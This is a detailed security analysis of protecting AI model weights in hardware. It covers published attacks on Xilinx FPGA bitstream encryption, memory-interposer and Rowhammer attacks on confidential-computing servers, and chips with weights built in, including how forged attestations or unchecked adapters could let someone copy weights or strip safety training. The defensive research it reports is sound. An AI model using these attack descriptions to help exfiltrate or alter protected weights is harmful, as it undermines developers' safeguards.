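The attack used a computer and a small off-the-shelf microcontroller board, connected to the FPGA's programming port. Manufacturers often leave this port accessible because they use it for testing. The attack worked entirely through the chip's normal digital connections, so it did not require opening the package or detecting a faint signal. It therefore needed no laboratory and gave the same result every time.

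The first break mainly required expertise. Ender and colleagues found the flaw by studying Xilinx's public documentation and experimenting, and they thought someone could have found it earlier by building a formal model of the documented behaviour. Repeating the attack was cheap. If a manufacturer gave each unit its own key, an attacker who wanted to completely rewrite a thousand Kintex-7 devices would need about 3,700 hours of machine time, which they could divide among many inexpensive boards. If all the units shared a key, one forged file would work on every device. Ender and colleagues say a shared key is tempting for manufacturers because it makes keys much easier to manage. An attacker who only wanted to copy the design would need one unit in either case.

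A model's size would give some protection against a leak this slow. At four bytes every 7.9 milliseconds, reading a 16-gigabyte file would take about a year, or a little over five weeks with ten devices that shared a key. But a defender can't count on every leak being slow, and size offers no comparable delay after a side-channel attack, because an attacker who has extracted the key can decrypt the entire file on an ordinary computer.

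### Why Xilinx could not patch it

Ender and colleagues reported Starbleed to Xilinx on 24 September 2019. The next day, Xilinx confirmed the flaw and said it could not be patched without changing the silicon. The flaw is in the configuration engine, which has to work before the FPGA has loaded anything. Xilinx had therefore built the engine as a permanent circuit that customers could not reprogram, unlike almost everything else on the chip.

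Ruhr University Bochum (2020), where some of the researchers worked, announced that only replacing the chip would fix the vulnerability. Replacement is expensive for machines that stay in use for decades, and a new FPGA may also need a new circuit board. For existing products, Ender and colleagues could suggest only partial measures: making a design harder to understand after a theft, or adding wiring to the board that would erase a battery-powered key during an attack. The added wiring requires changes to the board and relies on parts outside the chip, although bitstream encryption is supposed to make such parts unnecessary.

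Neither measure would do much to protect a model. Obfuscating a circuit makes it harder for a thief to modify, but an attacker can fine-tune weights without understanding what any of them does.

### Xilinx's reply

Xilinx disputed how much Starbleed mattered. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Starbleed*) that the only proven attack method required "close, physical access" to the system, and that an attacker with such access poses many other threats. The company advised customers to build products that make physical access difficult.

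The first part was accurate. Ender and colleagues demonstrated the attack over a wired connection. They considered a remote version possible where a networked microcontroller configures the FPGA, but did not carry one out. William Wong's *Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren't as Bad as You Think* (Electronic Design, 2020) largely supports Xilinx. Wong accepted that the attacks were valid but called them relatively minor compared with other threats to the same systems, partly because remote access to the necessary connections can be difficult.

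Manufacturers encrypt bitstreams largely to stop people who have the product from copying its design, so the protection has to work against attackers with physical access. The same is true of an AI device whose owner wants to remove the safety training. Advice to keep attackers away from the chip may reassure a factory that keeps its machines behind locked doors, but it doesn't apply when the attacker owns the device.

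Xilinx also wrote in its advisory that Starbleed did not weaken the chips' security because it was about as complex as known power-analysis attacks. This is partly true. Moradi and Schneider had already extracted keys from 7-Series chips four years earlier, and anyone with the AES key could also read the HMAC key and forge files, so Starbleed added little to what a skilled laboratory could do. But it let more people read and forge the files, since they no longer needed an oscilloscope or experience with noisy measurements, and this seriously weakened a protection that works by making attacks difficult.

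### A flaw in software that Xilinx could patch

In the same advisory, Xilinx stated that its Zynq-7000 chips, which combine an FPGA with an ordinary processor, resisted Starbleed because they authenticated files before using them. Ravi, Jati and Bhasin (2023), in *Breaking RSA Authentication on Zynq-7000 SoC and Beyond*, found an exception. The Zynq-7000 checks digital signatures made with RSA, a public-key method, partly in start-up software that Xilinx supplies. This software twice read a table describing the rest of the system from memory outside the chip, checked the second copy, and then used the first. An attacker who could supply different copies could therefore get around the signature check. Ravi and colleagues then used a version of Starbleed to recover an encrypted bitstream.

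Their demonstration was not a complete attack. Even in the later conference version, *Achilles Heel in Secure Boot* (Ravi, Jati and Bhasin, 2024), they had to make a small change to the start-up software. A real attacker could not make that change, because the software is itself encrypted and signed. The researchers believed that specialised hardware would remove the need for it. The work proves that the flaw existed, but gives no reliable figure for the cost of exploiting it.

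The flaw had been in the software for more than ten years. Ravi and colleagues reported it on 8 March 2022, and Xilinx published a corrected version on 25 March, the day after confirming the problem. Chips already sold have had no such fix for Starbleed. A patch protects a product only if the manufacturer installs it and the device refuses the old software, which still has a valid signature.

### What the next generation fixed

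Xilinx had improved the protection in its UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips before it knew of Starbleed. These chips can check an RSA signature before decrypting anything, so an attacker can't get altered commands into the decryption circuit. This also makes side-channel attacks harder, because the attacker can no longer choose what the chip decrypts. When a designer uses encryption without signatures, the chip checks the file in small pieces as they arrive, instead of waiting for the end of the file.

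Manufacturers also responded to power analysis. *Side-Channel Analysis of the Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ Encryption Engine* (2021) describes a defence called key rolling, in which the chip changes keys as it works through a file to limit how many measurements an attacker can take of each key. Microchip, in *Bitstream Encryption and Authentication*, describes a similar design that alters the key after every block. Smartcard designers mask individual calculations, but changing keys is especially useful for a large file, because a longer file would otherwise give the attacker more measurements of the same key. A file of weights would need this defence even more, because it is usually larger than a bitstream.

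The new features protected chips only if customers chose the right settings. In *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022), members of the Starbleed team described four attacks on UltraScale chips with settings that Xilinx did not recommend. One defeated the piece-by-piece check and made Starbleed possible again. The recommended settings prevented all four attacks, but the chips have many options, and the researchers thought some customers had probably chosen insecure ones. Researchers at the security company F-Secure had earlier found a similar weakness in Zynq UltraScale+ chips that used encryption without signatures.

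### JustSTART

The next flaw affected the signature check itself. *JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could load an unauthorised design onto UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips even when the customer had permanently set the chip to require RSA signatures.

The flaw came partly from the size of the file. To check a bitstream's signature before using it, the chip has to store the whole file. A separate memory would have taken up too much space, so Xilinx had the chip load the design into the logic cells where it would run. But the signature did not cover the part of the file that triggered the check, so an attacker could leave that part out and start the loaded design unchecked.

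A chip that checked a model's weights at start-up would have the same storage problem on a much larger scale. It could not hold all 16 gigabytes internally while verifying them, so it would have to check the file in pieces or leave it in external memory, where an attacker might change it after the check.

JustSTART lets an attacker bypass the integrity check but not read an encrypted design. The chip decrypts the design only after the check, so skipping the check leaves it encrypted. Ender, Hahn and colleagues tried to extend the attack to read encrypted designs and failed. Customers can therefore block the attack by setting a permanent fuse that makes the chip accept only encrypted bitstreams. AMD, which has owned Xilinx since 2022, recommends this in its *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024). AMD adds that customers who don't need to keep the design secret don't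 have to give the encryption key special protection. They need encryption only to force the chip through the authenticated start-up.

JustSTART is less damaging than Starbleed because customers can work around it without replacing the chip, though the flawed circuit is still permanent. To do so, someone has to change the setting on each device and supply it with an encrypted file.

Customers had good reasons to use signatures without encryption. Ender, Hahn and colleagues mention open-source designs, which anyone can already read, and US Department of Defense guidance that recommends authentication alone against an adversary who wants to replace one bitstream with another. An open-weight model in a locked device also needs only integrity protection, so its manufacturer might reasonably choose the same setting, which turned out to be vulnerable.

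The researchers found JustSTART by automated trial and error. Their software generated slightly altered bitstreams, loaded them onto a real chip, and recorded any unexpected response. The simplest successful search tried 32,768 bitstreams on a single board in 17 hours. The same software rediscovered Starbleed on a group of 15 7-Series boards in about 46 hours, although its developers already knew about that flaw. The whole project ran about 83 million tests in roughly two weeks. These are short search times for a first break of security circuits that Xilinx sold for years, although they leave out the time that experts spent designing the tests.

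### Making the protection replaceable

One way to avoid another Starbleed is to put less of the protection in permanent circuits. Ender and colleagues discuss a scheme by Unterstein and colleagues in which the FPGA first loads a small bitstream containing a decryption circuit, which then decrypts the main design. If researchers find a flaw in that circuit, the manufacturer can send out a better version. The small bitstream doesn't need to be secret, so the permanent silicon only has to check its signature.

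In 2020, Ender and colleagues listed the Zynq-7000, UltraScale and UltraScale+ as chips with the signature checks this design requires. Researchers have since reported authentication flaws in all three. The JustSTART attack is the more direct problem because it defeats the check on signed but unencrypted bitstreams, and that check is the design's only permanent protection.

A developer could protect weights in a similar way, with replaceable software that decrypts and checks them and a small permanent circuit that checks the software. The developer could then repair most later mistakes, though a mistake in the permanent circuit would let an attacker replace everything that depends on it. But the circuit would be much smaller than a complete decryption system, and the manufacturer could run searches like the 17-hour one on prototypes before selling any chips.

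## Confidential computing: encrypted weights on AI servers

A hospital may want to run a developer's AI model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building. The developer then has to put the model's weights on a machine it doesn't control. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes such machines as untrusted from the model owner's point of view. NVIDIA makes graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run many of the largest models, and offers a technology called confidential computing to address this problem.

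Encryption protects files in storage and in transit over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt a file to use it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during use too. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that is supposed to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. This protection has to last as long as the model runs, whereas a bitstream is decrypted at start-up.

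### How the weights reach the chip

The developer should release the key only once it knows what system will receive it. The sequence below follows Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) and a description of key release on NVIDIA's developer site.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the hospital's server. The key stays elsewhere, with a service called a key broker.
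2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software inside a physical one. The processor encrypts this one's memory with keys that the server's own operating system never has.
3. The GPU starts in confidential mode, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It agrees on a temporary key with its driver, the control software in the virtual machine, and the two encrypt everything they send each other.
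4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed statement about what hardware and software is running. A verifier compares both statements with what the developer expects.
5. If they match, the key broker releases the key into the protected memory. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

The fourth step matters most, because it determines who gets the key. The processor's statement includes a measurement, or digital fingerprint, of the software that the virtual machine loaded. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes how the GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the silicon and measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA, so the verifier can tell a real GPU from an imitation.

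### What this protects, and from whom

If everything works, the weights are readable only inside the virtual machine and the GPU. The operator can switch the server off but can't read the weights. An intruder who has taken over the server's operating system can't read them either, and neither can another customer of the same cloud company.

This guards against both altered copies and rewriting in place. Attestation can also block adapters, which the pharmacy machine's signature check missed. A TEE's measurement covers the software that loads the weights, so a developer can release the key only to software that rejects adapters and never saves a decrypted copy. That software still has to be well written, because a flawed version would pass attestation if the developer had approved it.

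### From the H100 to Vera Rubin

The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the company's first GPU with these features. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) presents it as the result of gradual development. An earlier GPU, the V100, could check that its firmware was genuine, and the next generations added encrypted firmware and an external chip that checked the firmware again. The H100 could take part in a TEE only when paired with a main processor that had its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

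According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. That memory is inside the GPU's package, so it is much harder to reach than the memory modules plugged into a server's motherboard. A large model also has to be split across several GPUs, and Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the H100's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

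The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell also encrypts the high-bandwidth memory, though the study could not test this because no cloud company yet offered the chips in confidential mode. A year later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described the weights, the users' prompts and the model's intermediate results as protected whenever they are in the processor, in the GPU or moving between them.

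NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026. VentureBeat called it the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole server rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack's 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors as a single security domain. Vera is NVIDIA's own processor, so the rack should not depend on Intel's or AMD's TEE.

Confidential computing slows AI servers only slightly. NVIDIA measured performance on Blackwell with the protection on at up to 98% of performance with it off. That is a best case, but a slowdown close to 2% is small enough for customers to leave the protection on.

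### Changing weights that are already loaded

Attestation describes what a machine loaded when it started. It doesn't reveal later changes to the weights, and researchers have shown that such changes are possible without touching the hardware.

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computers for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU. The attack flipped eight bits in the memory of an RTX A6000, a GPU for workstations and servers. The attacker shared the GPU with the victim but had no physical access to it and no permission to access the victim's data.

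Flipping one bit could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%, because a flip in the wrong part of a number can make a weight enormously larger. Such sabotage differs from removing safety training, because someone who wants harmful but competent answers has no use for a model that can no longer recognise anything.

The defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data so that it can repair a single flipped bit. NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. On the A6000, this slowed AI models by up to about 10% and used about 6% of the memory. The machine's administrator controls this setting, which is adequate when the attacker is another customer. A hostile administrator could turn it off, but on a server without a TEE, that person could replace the weights file instead of flipping bits.

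### Three attacks on server memory

People with physical access to servers posed a larger problem for confidential computing. Three attacks made public in September and October 2025 all used a small circuit board, called an interposer, placed between a server's memory and its motherboard.

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack's interposer costs less than 50 euros. WireTap used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the newer DDR5, also for less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000.

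| Attack | Memory | Reported hardware cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access | The attestation key of Intel's SGX, an older TEE |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

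These prices don't include the server or the experts' time. Still, Chuang and colleagues think computer hobbyists could carry out their attack. The Intel machines they broke were fully updated and had trusted status.

Reports of the time needed are less reliable. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack", and other writers have repeated the figure. Chuang and colleagues' summary of their work gives no duration. Three minutes might describe the final stage on a prepared machine, but it would be a poor estimate of the whole attack. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap researchers had the key within 45 minutes.

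### Why the processors were vulnerable

Goodin traces all three attacks to the way server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result under the same key. An observer can't read the data directly but can tell when a value repeats, and during some calculations the pattern of repeats reveals a secret.

NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Mandakolathur call this weakness "unacceptable" for the connection between processor and GPU, and explain that NVIDIA's encryption there changes with every message. Both ends of the connection can keep track of the changes by counting messages. Memory is harder to protect this way, because the processor may return to any block at any time and would need to keep a separate count for each one.

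Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, did something like this. It varied its encryption every time it wrote to memory, but it protected only a few hundred megabytes, too little for a 16-gigabyte file of weights. When Intel moved the technology to servers, it raised the limit to about a terabyte but gave up the varying encryption, along with protections against altering data or replaying old data. As with bitstreams, having more data to protect made defense harder.

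Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption circuit in existing processors, so this flaw, like Starbleed, is permanent in the chips already sold. Software can partly compensate. Goodin describes a suggestion to store a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data, but that would double the memory a program needs. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from these attacks, notes that Intel discontinued the stronger version partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic.

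### How a processor's key undermined the GPU

None of the three attacks broke an NVIDIA GPU, and the weights of a running model are mostly in the GPU's memory, which these interposers can't reach. TEE.fail still undermined NVIDIA's protection, because half of the evidence that a developer receives comes from the CPU.

An attacker with a processor's attestation key can sign a false statement that a protected virtual machine is running approved software. The GPU's own statement should have been a second check, but Goodin explains that it did not identify which virtual machine was using the GPU, so the researchers could present a genuine statement from a GPU in a different computer. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI programs without TEE protection, and they did not need to own a GPU that supported attestation.

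Their demonstrations used a programming tool and a chatbot interface, not a commercial developer's weights, but the implication for weights is fairly direct. If a key broker relies on those two statements and both can be misleading, the broker will release the key to an unprotected machine. The machine's owner can then copy the weights and remove the safety training.

Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so in principle stealing one key compromises only one processor. But the damage spreads further, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, because a verifier can't detect that a key is stolen and so accepts anything signed with it. The weights may already have gone to a false TEE by the time anyone revokes the key.

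### What the manufacturers replied

Intel says in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told Goodin that fuller protection was possible but would significantly raise the total cost of owning a server.

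NVIDIA's position is less clear. It told Goodin that physical controls, together with controls such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. In NVIDIA's paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" in scope and exclude only "sophisticated" ones, although Goodin writes that all three companies exclude physical attacks. They also list among NVIDIA's goals that interposers on server memory must not leak data or code. The version with that goal is dated August 2025, two months before TEE.fail. But the paper leaves the encryption of server memory to the processor makers, and Intel and AMD had never promised to stop interposers. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could reasonably have expected protection against interposers, which no company was providing.

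Such misunderstandings seem to have been common. Goodin found confusing or false statements about physical protection from several large technology companies and more than a dozen other organisations. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to excluding physical access, because it is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address.

Schneier is right about customers who buy a TEE so that they don't have to trust the server's operator. But a manufacturer is entitled to sell a product that stops only software attacks, provided it says so clearly. Software attacks are a large part of the threat to cloud customers.

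### A guarded data centre

The manufacturers' answer is good when the server is in a well-run data centre. An outsider would have to get past guards and cameras, open the right machine, fit the interposer and control the operating system. The equipment may cost $1,000, but getting it into place could cost far more. The cloud company could do all this easily, but it would be betraying its own customers, so this case falls under CNAS's minimally adversarial setting.

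Even there, according to KU Leuven, maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide a route to the motherboard, and Battering RAM leaves no trace. Goodin raises the possibility that a government could order a cloud company to attack its own TEE. A developer that fears an intelligence agency therefore can't rely much on physical security if the agency can compel access.

Guards also can't stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, that used flaws in the chip's firmware and access controls to extract the root secret behind its attestation keys. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that recovered a model's weights from patterns in encrypted memory. Manufacturers can and often do patch software flaws, but a TEE needs secure software as well as physical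 security.

Ordinary attestation also doesn't show whether the server is in a data centre, because it identifies only the chip and its software. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user has no way to tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or in "an attacker's basement".

Since the attacks, some operators have begun to add this information. Chuang and colleagues describe two methods, one that verifies a server's location and a stricter one that accepts only particular processors known to be in secure places. Secret Network, a blockchain service whose master key the researchers extracted in a test, now admits only machines on an approved list. A developer could likewise release the keys to its weights only to processors in data centres it has inspected. That would probably stop someone with a forged attestation from an unknown machine. But the developer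 would then depend largely on the security of those buildings and on the people who run them, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### A server that the attacker owns

The hospital's server room is different because any guards there work for the hospital, which is the party the developer is worried about. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing for this setting, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* page gives the example of Dell and SpaceXAI protecting proprietary weights on customers' own premises.

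Most hospitals would never attack a supplier's software, and the TEE still protects the weights from a hacker who gets into the hospital's network. But a developer with thousands of such customers has to consider the least honest of them, or a criminal who sets up a company to become a customer. This attacker can open the server in private, spend weeks on the attack and try again after a mistake. Fear of discovery does little to deter an attack that leaves no trace for an inspector to find.

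That attacker needs less than $1,000 of equipment, the time of somebody skilled enough to reproduce published research, and a server, which a customer already has. The attack would have to succeed only once. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but few developers had yet put valuable weights in customers' hands, so there had been little to steal.

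A list of approved processors does not help here, because the dishonest customer's processor is on it. The developer would have to use hardware that reacts when somebody opens the server, such as a sealed enclosure that erases its keys, or keep its most capable models out of customers' buildings.

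## Chips with the model's weights built in

Most of the attacks described so far targeted something the chip had to keep secret or check, such as a key, a signature or a file from outside. A manufacturer can avoid many of these attacks by making the model's weights part of the circuit. The device then has no weights file for an attacker to replace, and software cannot change the weights because they are fixed in the hardware.

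Companies are developing such chips to make AI faster and cheaper to run, and any security is a side effect. An ordinary chip rereads the weights from memory for every token, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a chip with built-in weights and estimates how much energy it would save. For a model with 7 billion weights, an ordinary device uses about 2.24 joules per token to fetch them, or about 45 watts at 20 tokens a second, not counting the arithmetic.

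### How a weight becomes part of a circuit

A chip has many layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. Manufacturers print each layer with a photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. If a weight's value is built into a mask's pattern, every chip made with that mask permanently holds that value in the same place.

A model's weights can be built into a chip using mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents depend on the chip's layout. A cell might hold a 1 where the layout includes a connection and a 0 where it does not. Makers of game cartridges used ROM in the 1980s and 1990s, and a Canadian start-up called Taalas has adapted mask ROM for language models. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and do the multiplication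 for it, though he did not want to reveal how.

Another approach records the weights in the wiring. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a set of chips that run GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. The design uses a version of the model in which each weight has one of only 16 values, so many inputs are often multiplied by the same number. The chip adds those inputs before multiplying once. For example, if inputs a, b and c have the weights 3, 2 and 3, it calculates 3(a + c) + 2b instead of 3a + 2b + 3c. A wire carries each input to the part of the circuit that multiplies by its weight's value, so changing a weight from 3 to 2 would mean rerouting a wire.

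Li's design instead gives each weight its own small multiplying circuit. A circuit that can multiply by any number needs about 250 logic gates, but one that multiplies only by 0.375 needs about 16, because it can add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. The design leaves out the circuit for any weight that is close enough to zero.

Taalas has built a working chip. Liu and colleagues laid out and simulated theirs, while Li relied on simulation and small tests on an FPGA. Neither had manufactured the hardware, so their costs are estimates.

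With any of these methods, an attacker would find it extremely hard to rewrite the built-in weights in place. The chip does not load the weights, so nobody could swap them between a check and their use. Rowhammer would not affect them either, because they are not stored as electric charges. Focused ion beam machines can alter the wiring, but only in one spot at a time. Changing 1% of the weights in a model with 8 billion would take about two and a half years even at one edit per second, which is much faster than such machines work, and the attacker would have to repeat the job on the next chip.

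### Taalas and the HC1

Three engineers from Tenstorrent, another AI chip company, founded Taalas in Toronto in 2023. Its first chip, the HC1, has Llama 3.1 8B built in. This is an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the HC1 runs the model at nearly 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas said in February 2026 that this was 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200 GPU, at a tenth of the power.

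A finished HC1 can run only the model it was made for, but Taalas can adapt the design to a new model by changing two of the chip's more than 100 layers. Using a process it developed with the chip manufacturer TSMC, the company can turn a finished set of weights into working cards in about two months. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as getting a customised chip for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, a developer that spent $1 billion on training would pay about $10 million for the chip.

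A language model with eight billion weights is small, but larger models can be spread over several chips. Taalas planned a second generation that would hold about 20 billion weights per chip. The Next Platform guessed that DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, would need around 35 cards, which fits that density. A developer could therefore build a large model into a few dozen chips if it was willing to keep the same weights long enough to recover the cost.

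AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. On 17 November it announced that the purchase was complete, as 박 reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (2026). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, including up to about $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same total.

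AMD said it made the purchase for performance and efficiency, and its announcement does not mention protecting weights. AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs, and CBINEWS reports that customers would program the combined systems through AMD's ROCm software. This makes chips with built-in weights more likely to reach ordinary data centres. But GPUs keep their weights in rewritable memory, so a combined system might have only some of its weights built in.

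### Adapters in rewritable memory

The HC1 also contains SRAM, a fast kind of rewritable memory. Some of it stores the KV cache, which is data the model computes from the current conversation and reuses as it generates text. Kharya told The Next Platform that the SRAM also holds adapters and other customisations. Customers can therefore change how the model behaves even though they cannot change the weights in the mask ROM.

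The mathematics of LoRA shows why this matters. Let W be one of the model's grids of weights and x the numbers going into it, so that the original model calculates Wx. A LoRA adapter adds two much smaller grids, A and B, and the chip calculates

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x.

The right-hand side is exactly what a chip would calculate if its weights were W + BA instead of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter for it might have about 131,000, less than 1% as many, yet BA can alter the effect of every weight in the grid. An attacker who can load an adapter of their choice therefore does not need to change the mask ROM.

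Whether the HC1 protects safety training therefore depends on who can load adapters. None of the coverage in The Next Platform, AMD's announcement or CBINEWS describes a check on which adapters the chip accepts. This is only weak evidence that no check exists, because Taalas was keeping the details of its architecture secret when it unveiled the chip.

A check on adapters should be easier to build than a check on a complete model. The HC1 keeps its adapters in memory on the chip, so in principle it could load an adapter and verify its digital signature before using it. This avoids the storage problem of checking a complete model. The check could still have the kind of flaws that researchers found in FPGAs, and a well-placed fault might bypass it. A manufacturer could instead leave out support for adapters, but customers would lose a useful feature.

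Built-in weights make it easier to recover when somebody loads a bad adapter by mistake, because the original model stays intact, including its safety training. If a hospital's staff loaded a carelessly trained adapter, they could return to the original model by removing it. They would need a new copy from the developer if they had instead overwritten their only copy of the weights.

The two research designs also leave some of the model's behaviour open to change. Liu and colleagues keep the tables that turn each token into numbers in ordinary rewritable memory, and they list support for LoRA as future work. Li suggests a hybrid that would keep 30% to 40% of the weights in SRAM so that customers could fine-tune them. Even Li's basic design leaves much of the calculation, including the final choice of each token, to the computer the chip is plugged into. Whoever controls that computer can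 change that part of the calculation.

Customers want to adapt models to their own work, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep adding rewritable parts. Each part needs its own protection for the built-in weights to preserve the safety training.

### What it costs to make chips with different weights

Liu and colleagues calculated the cost of building GPT-oss 120B into chips. The straightforward method would need about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon. Manufacturers can print only a limited area at once, so the model would take up more than 200 chips. Each chip would hold different weights and need its own set of masks. At about $30 million a set, the masks would cost more than $6 billion in total.

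Their design stores the weights in the wiring, which takes up much less space, so it needs only 16 chips. It also confines the weights to a few of the upper metal layers, so all 16 chips can share most of their masks, including the most expensive ones. The masks would cost $64.6 million. Wafers, testing, packaging, design tools and other one-off costs would bring the total to $184 million.

If the developer later wanted to change only the weights, it could reuse the shared masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that this would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for new masks.

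That figure is what the owner of the design would pay for a new set of chips. Chips already in use would keep their old weights. An attacker would have a reason to spend the money only if they needed an altered model in this kind of hardware, perhaps to replace the chips in somebody else's machine. They would also need the design files and a willing manufacturer. Without the original design and masks, the cost would probably be closer to $184 million.

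Most attackers wouldn't replace the built-in weights, because they could download GPT-oss 120B, fine-tune it and run the altered copy on rented GPUs. The $44.3 million is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of getting an unsafe version of the model. At that price, though, replacing built-in weights is an industrial project, out of reach for nearly all criminals and hard to carry out in secret.

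The cost of changing the weights may also fall, because companies that sell these chips want to offer new models cheaply. Taalas already changes only two of the chip's layers for a new model. Smaller models also cost less to build in. Liu and colleagues estimate an initial cost of $38 million for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and $462 million for Kimi-K2, which has a trillion. The larger model has 125 times as many weights but costs about 12 times as much.

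If chips of this kind become cheap to order, an attacker might pose as a customer and supply altered weights. The manufacturer would be well placed to stop them, because it receives the weights before making the chips. It could test whether the model still refuses harmful requests and turn down the order if it does not. Nobody has a similar chance to inspect a model that an attacker fine-tunes on their own computer.

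### What it costs to read the weights off a chip

An attacker who wants an altered copy of a private model has to read the weights first. Building them into the chip makes this harder but does not encrypt them. Someone with enough skill and the right equipment can work out what a circuit does from its physical structure.

Li claims that the Immutable Tensor Architecture would raise the cost of extracting a model from $2,000 to more than $50,000. The lower figure is for copying weights from an ordinary GPU system with software. Li is inconsistent about this figure, since a chart gives $1,000 and the text says that the attack takes less than an hour and requires no equipment purchases. The claimed 25-fold increase is therefore based on an uncertain baseline.

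The higher figure is for an invasive attack, in which specialists remove the chip's layers, image them with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Li estimates that this would take three to six months for a chip made with an older, cheaper 28-nanometre process. Buying the equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million, while renting a laboratory would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a day.

At these rates, renting the laboratory for the whole project would cost much more than $50,000. Ninety days at $5,000 comes to $450,000, and 180 days at $10,000 comes to $1.8 million, before paying any of the experts. $50,000 would cover only five to ten days. An attacker might need the laboratory for a small part of the project and do the rest on ordinary computers, but Li does not divide the time this way. "More than $50,000" may be true, but it is probably too low as an estimate of the whole job.

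Even the larger figures are uncertain, because Li cites earlier work on reverse-engineering cryptographic chips and did not attempt the attack. An attacker would have to read far more from a chip with a 7-billion-weight model than from one that guards a key, and Li's design spreads the model over eight pieces of silicon. The HC1 and the chips that Liu and colleagues designed use 6- and 5-nanometre technology, whose smaller features should make imaging harder. But while one wrong bit makes a key useless, a model would probably still work with a small share of its weights slightly wrong, since developers already round weights to four bits with little loss of quality.

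Side-channel attacks could be cheaper. Li acknowledges that built-in weights leave a repeatable pattern in the chip's power use because they never change, and that someone with physical access might recover them by measuring this pattern over millions of cycles. The equipment Li lists includes a $50,000 oscilloscope and $20,000 of probes, a fraction of the cost of months in a laboratory. However, the weights contain much more data than a cryptographic key, and Li expects that extracting billions of them would require new techniques. Defences that mask the calculations or add noise would increase the chip's area and power use by 10% to 20%.

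All of these figures concern only copying. Rewriting the weights in place would cost much more for each device, and loading an adapter could cost almost nothing if the chip accepts any adapter.

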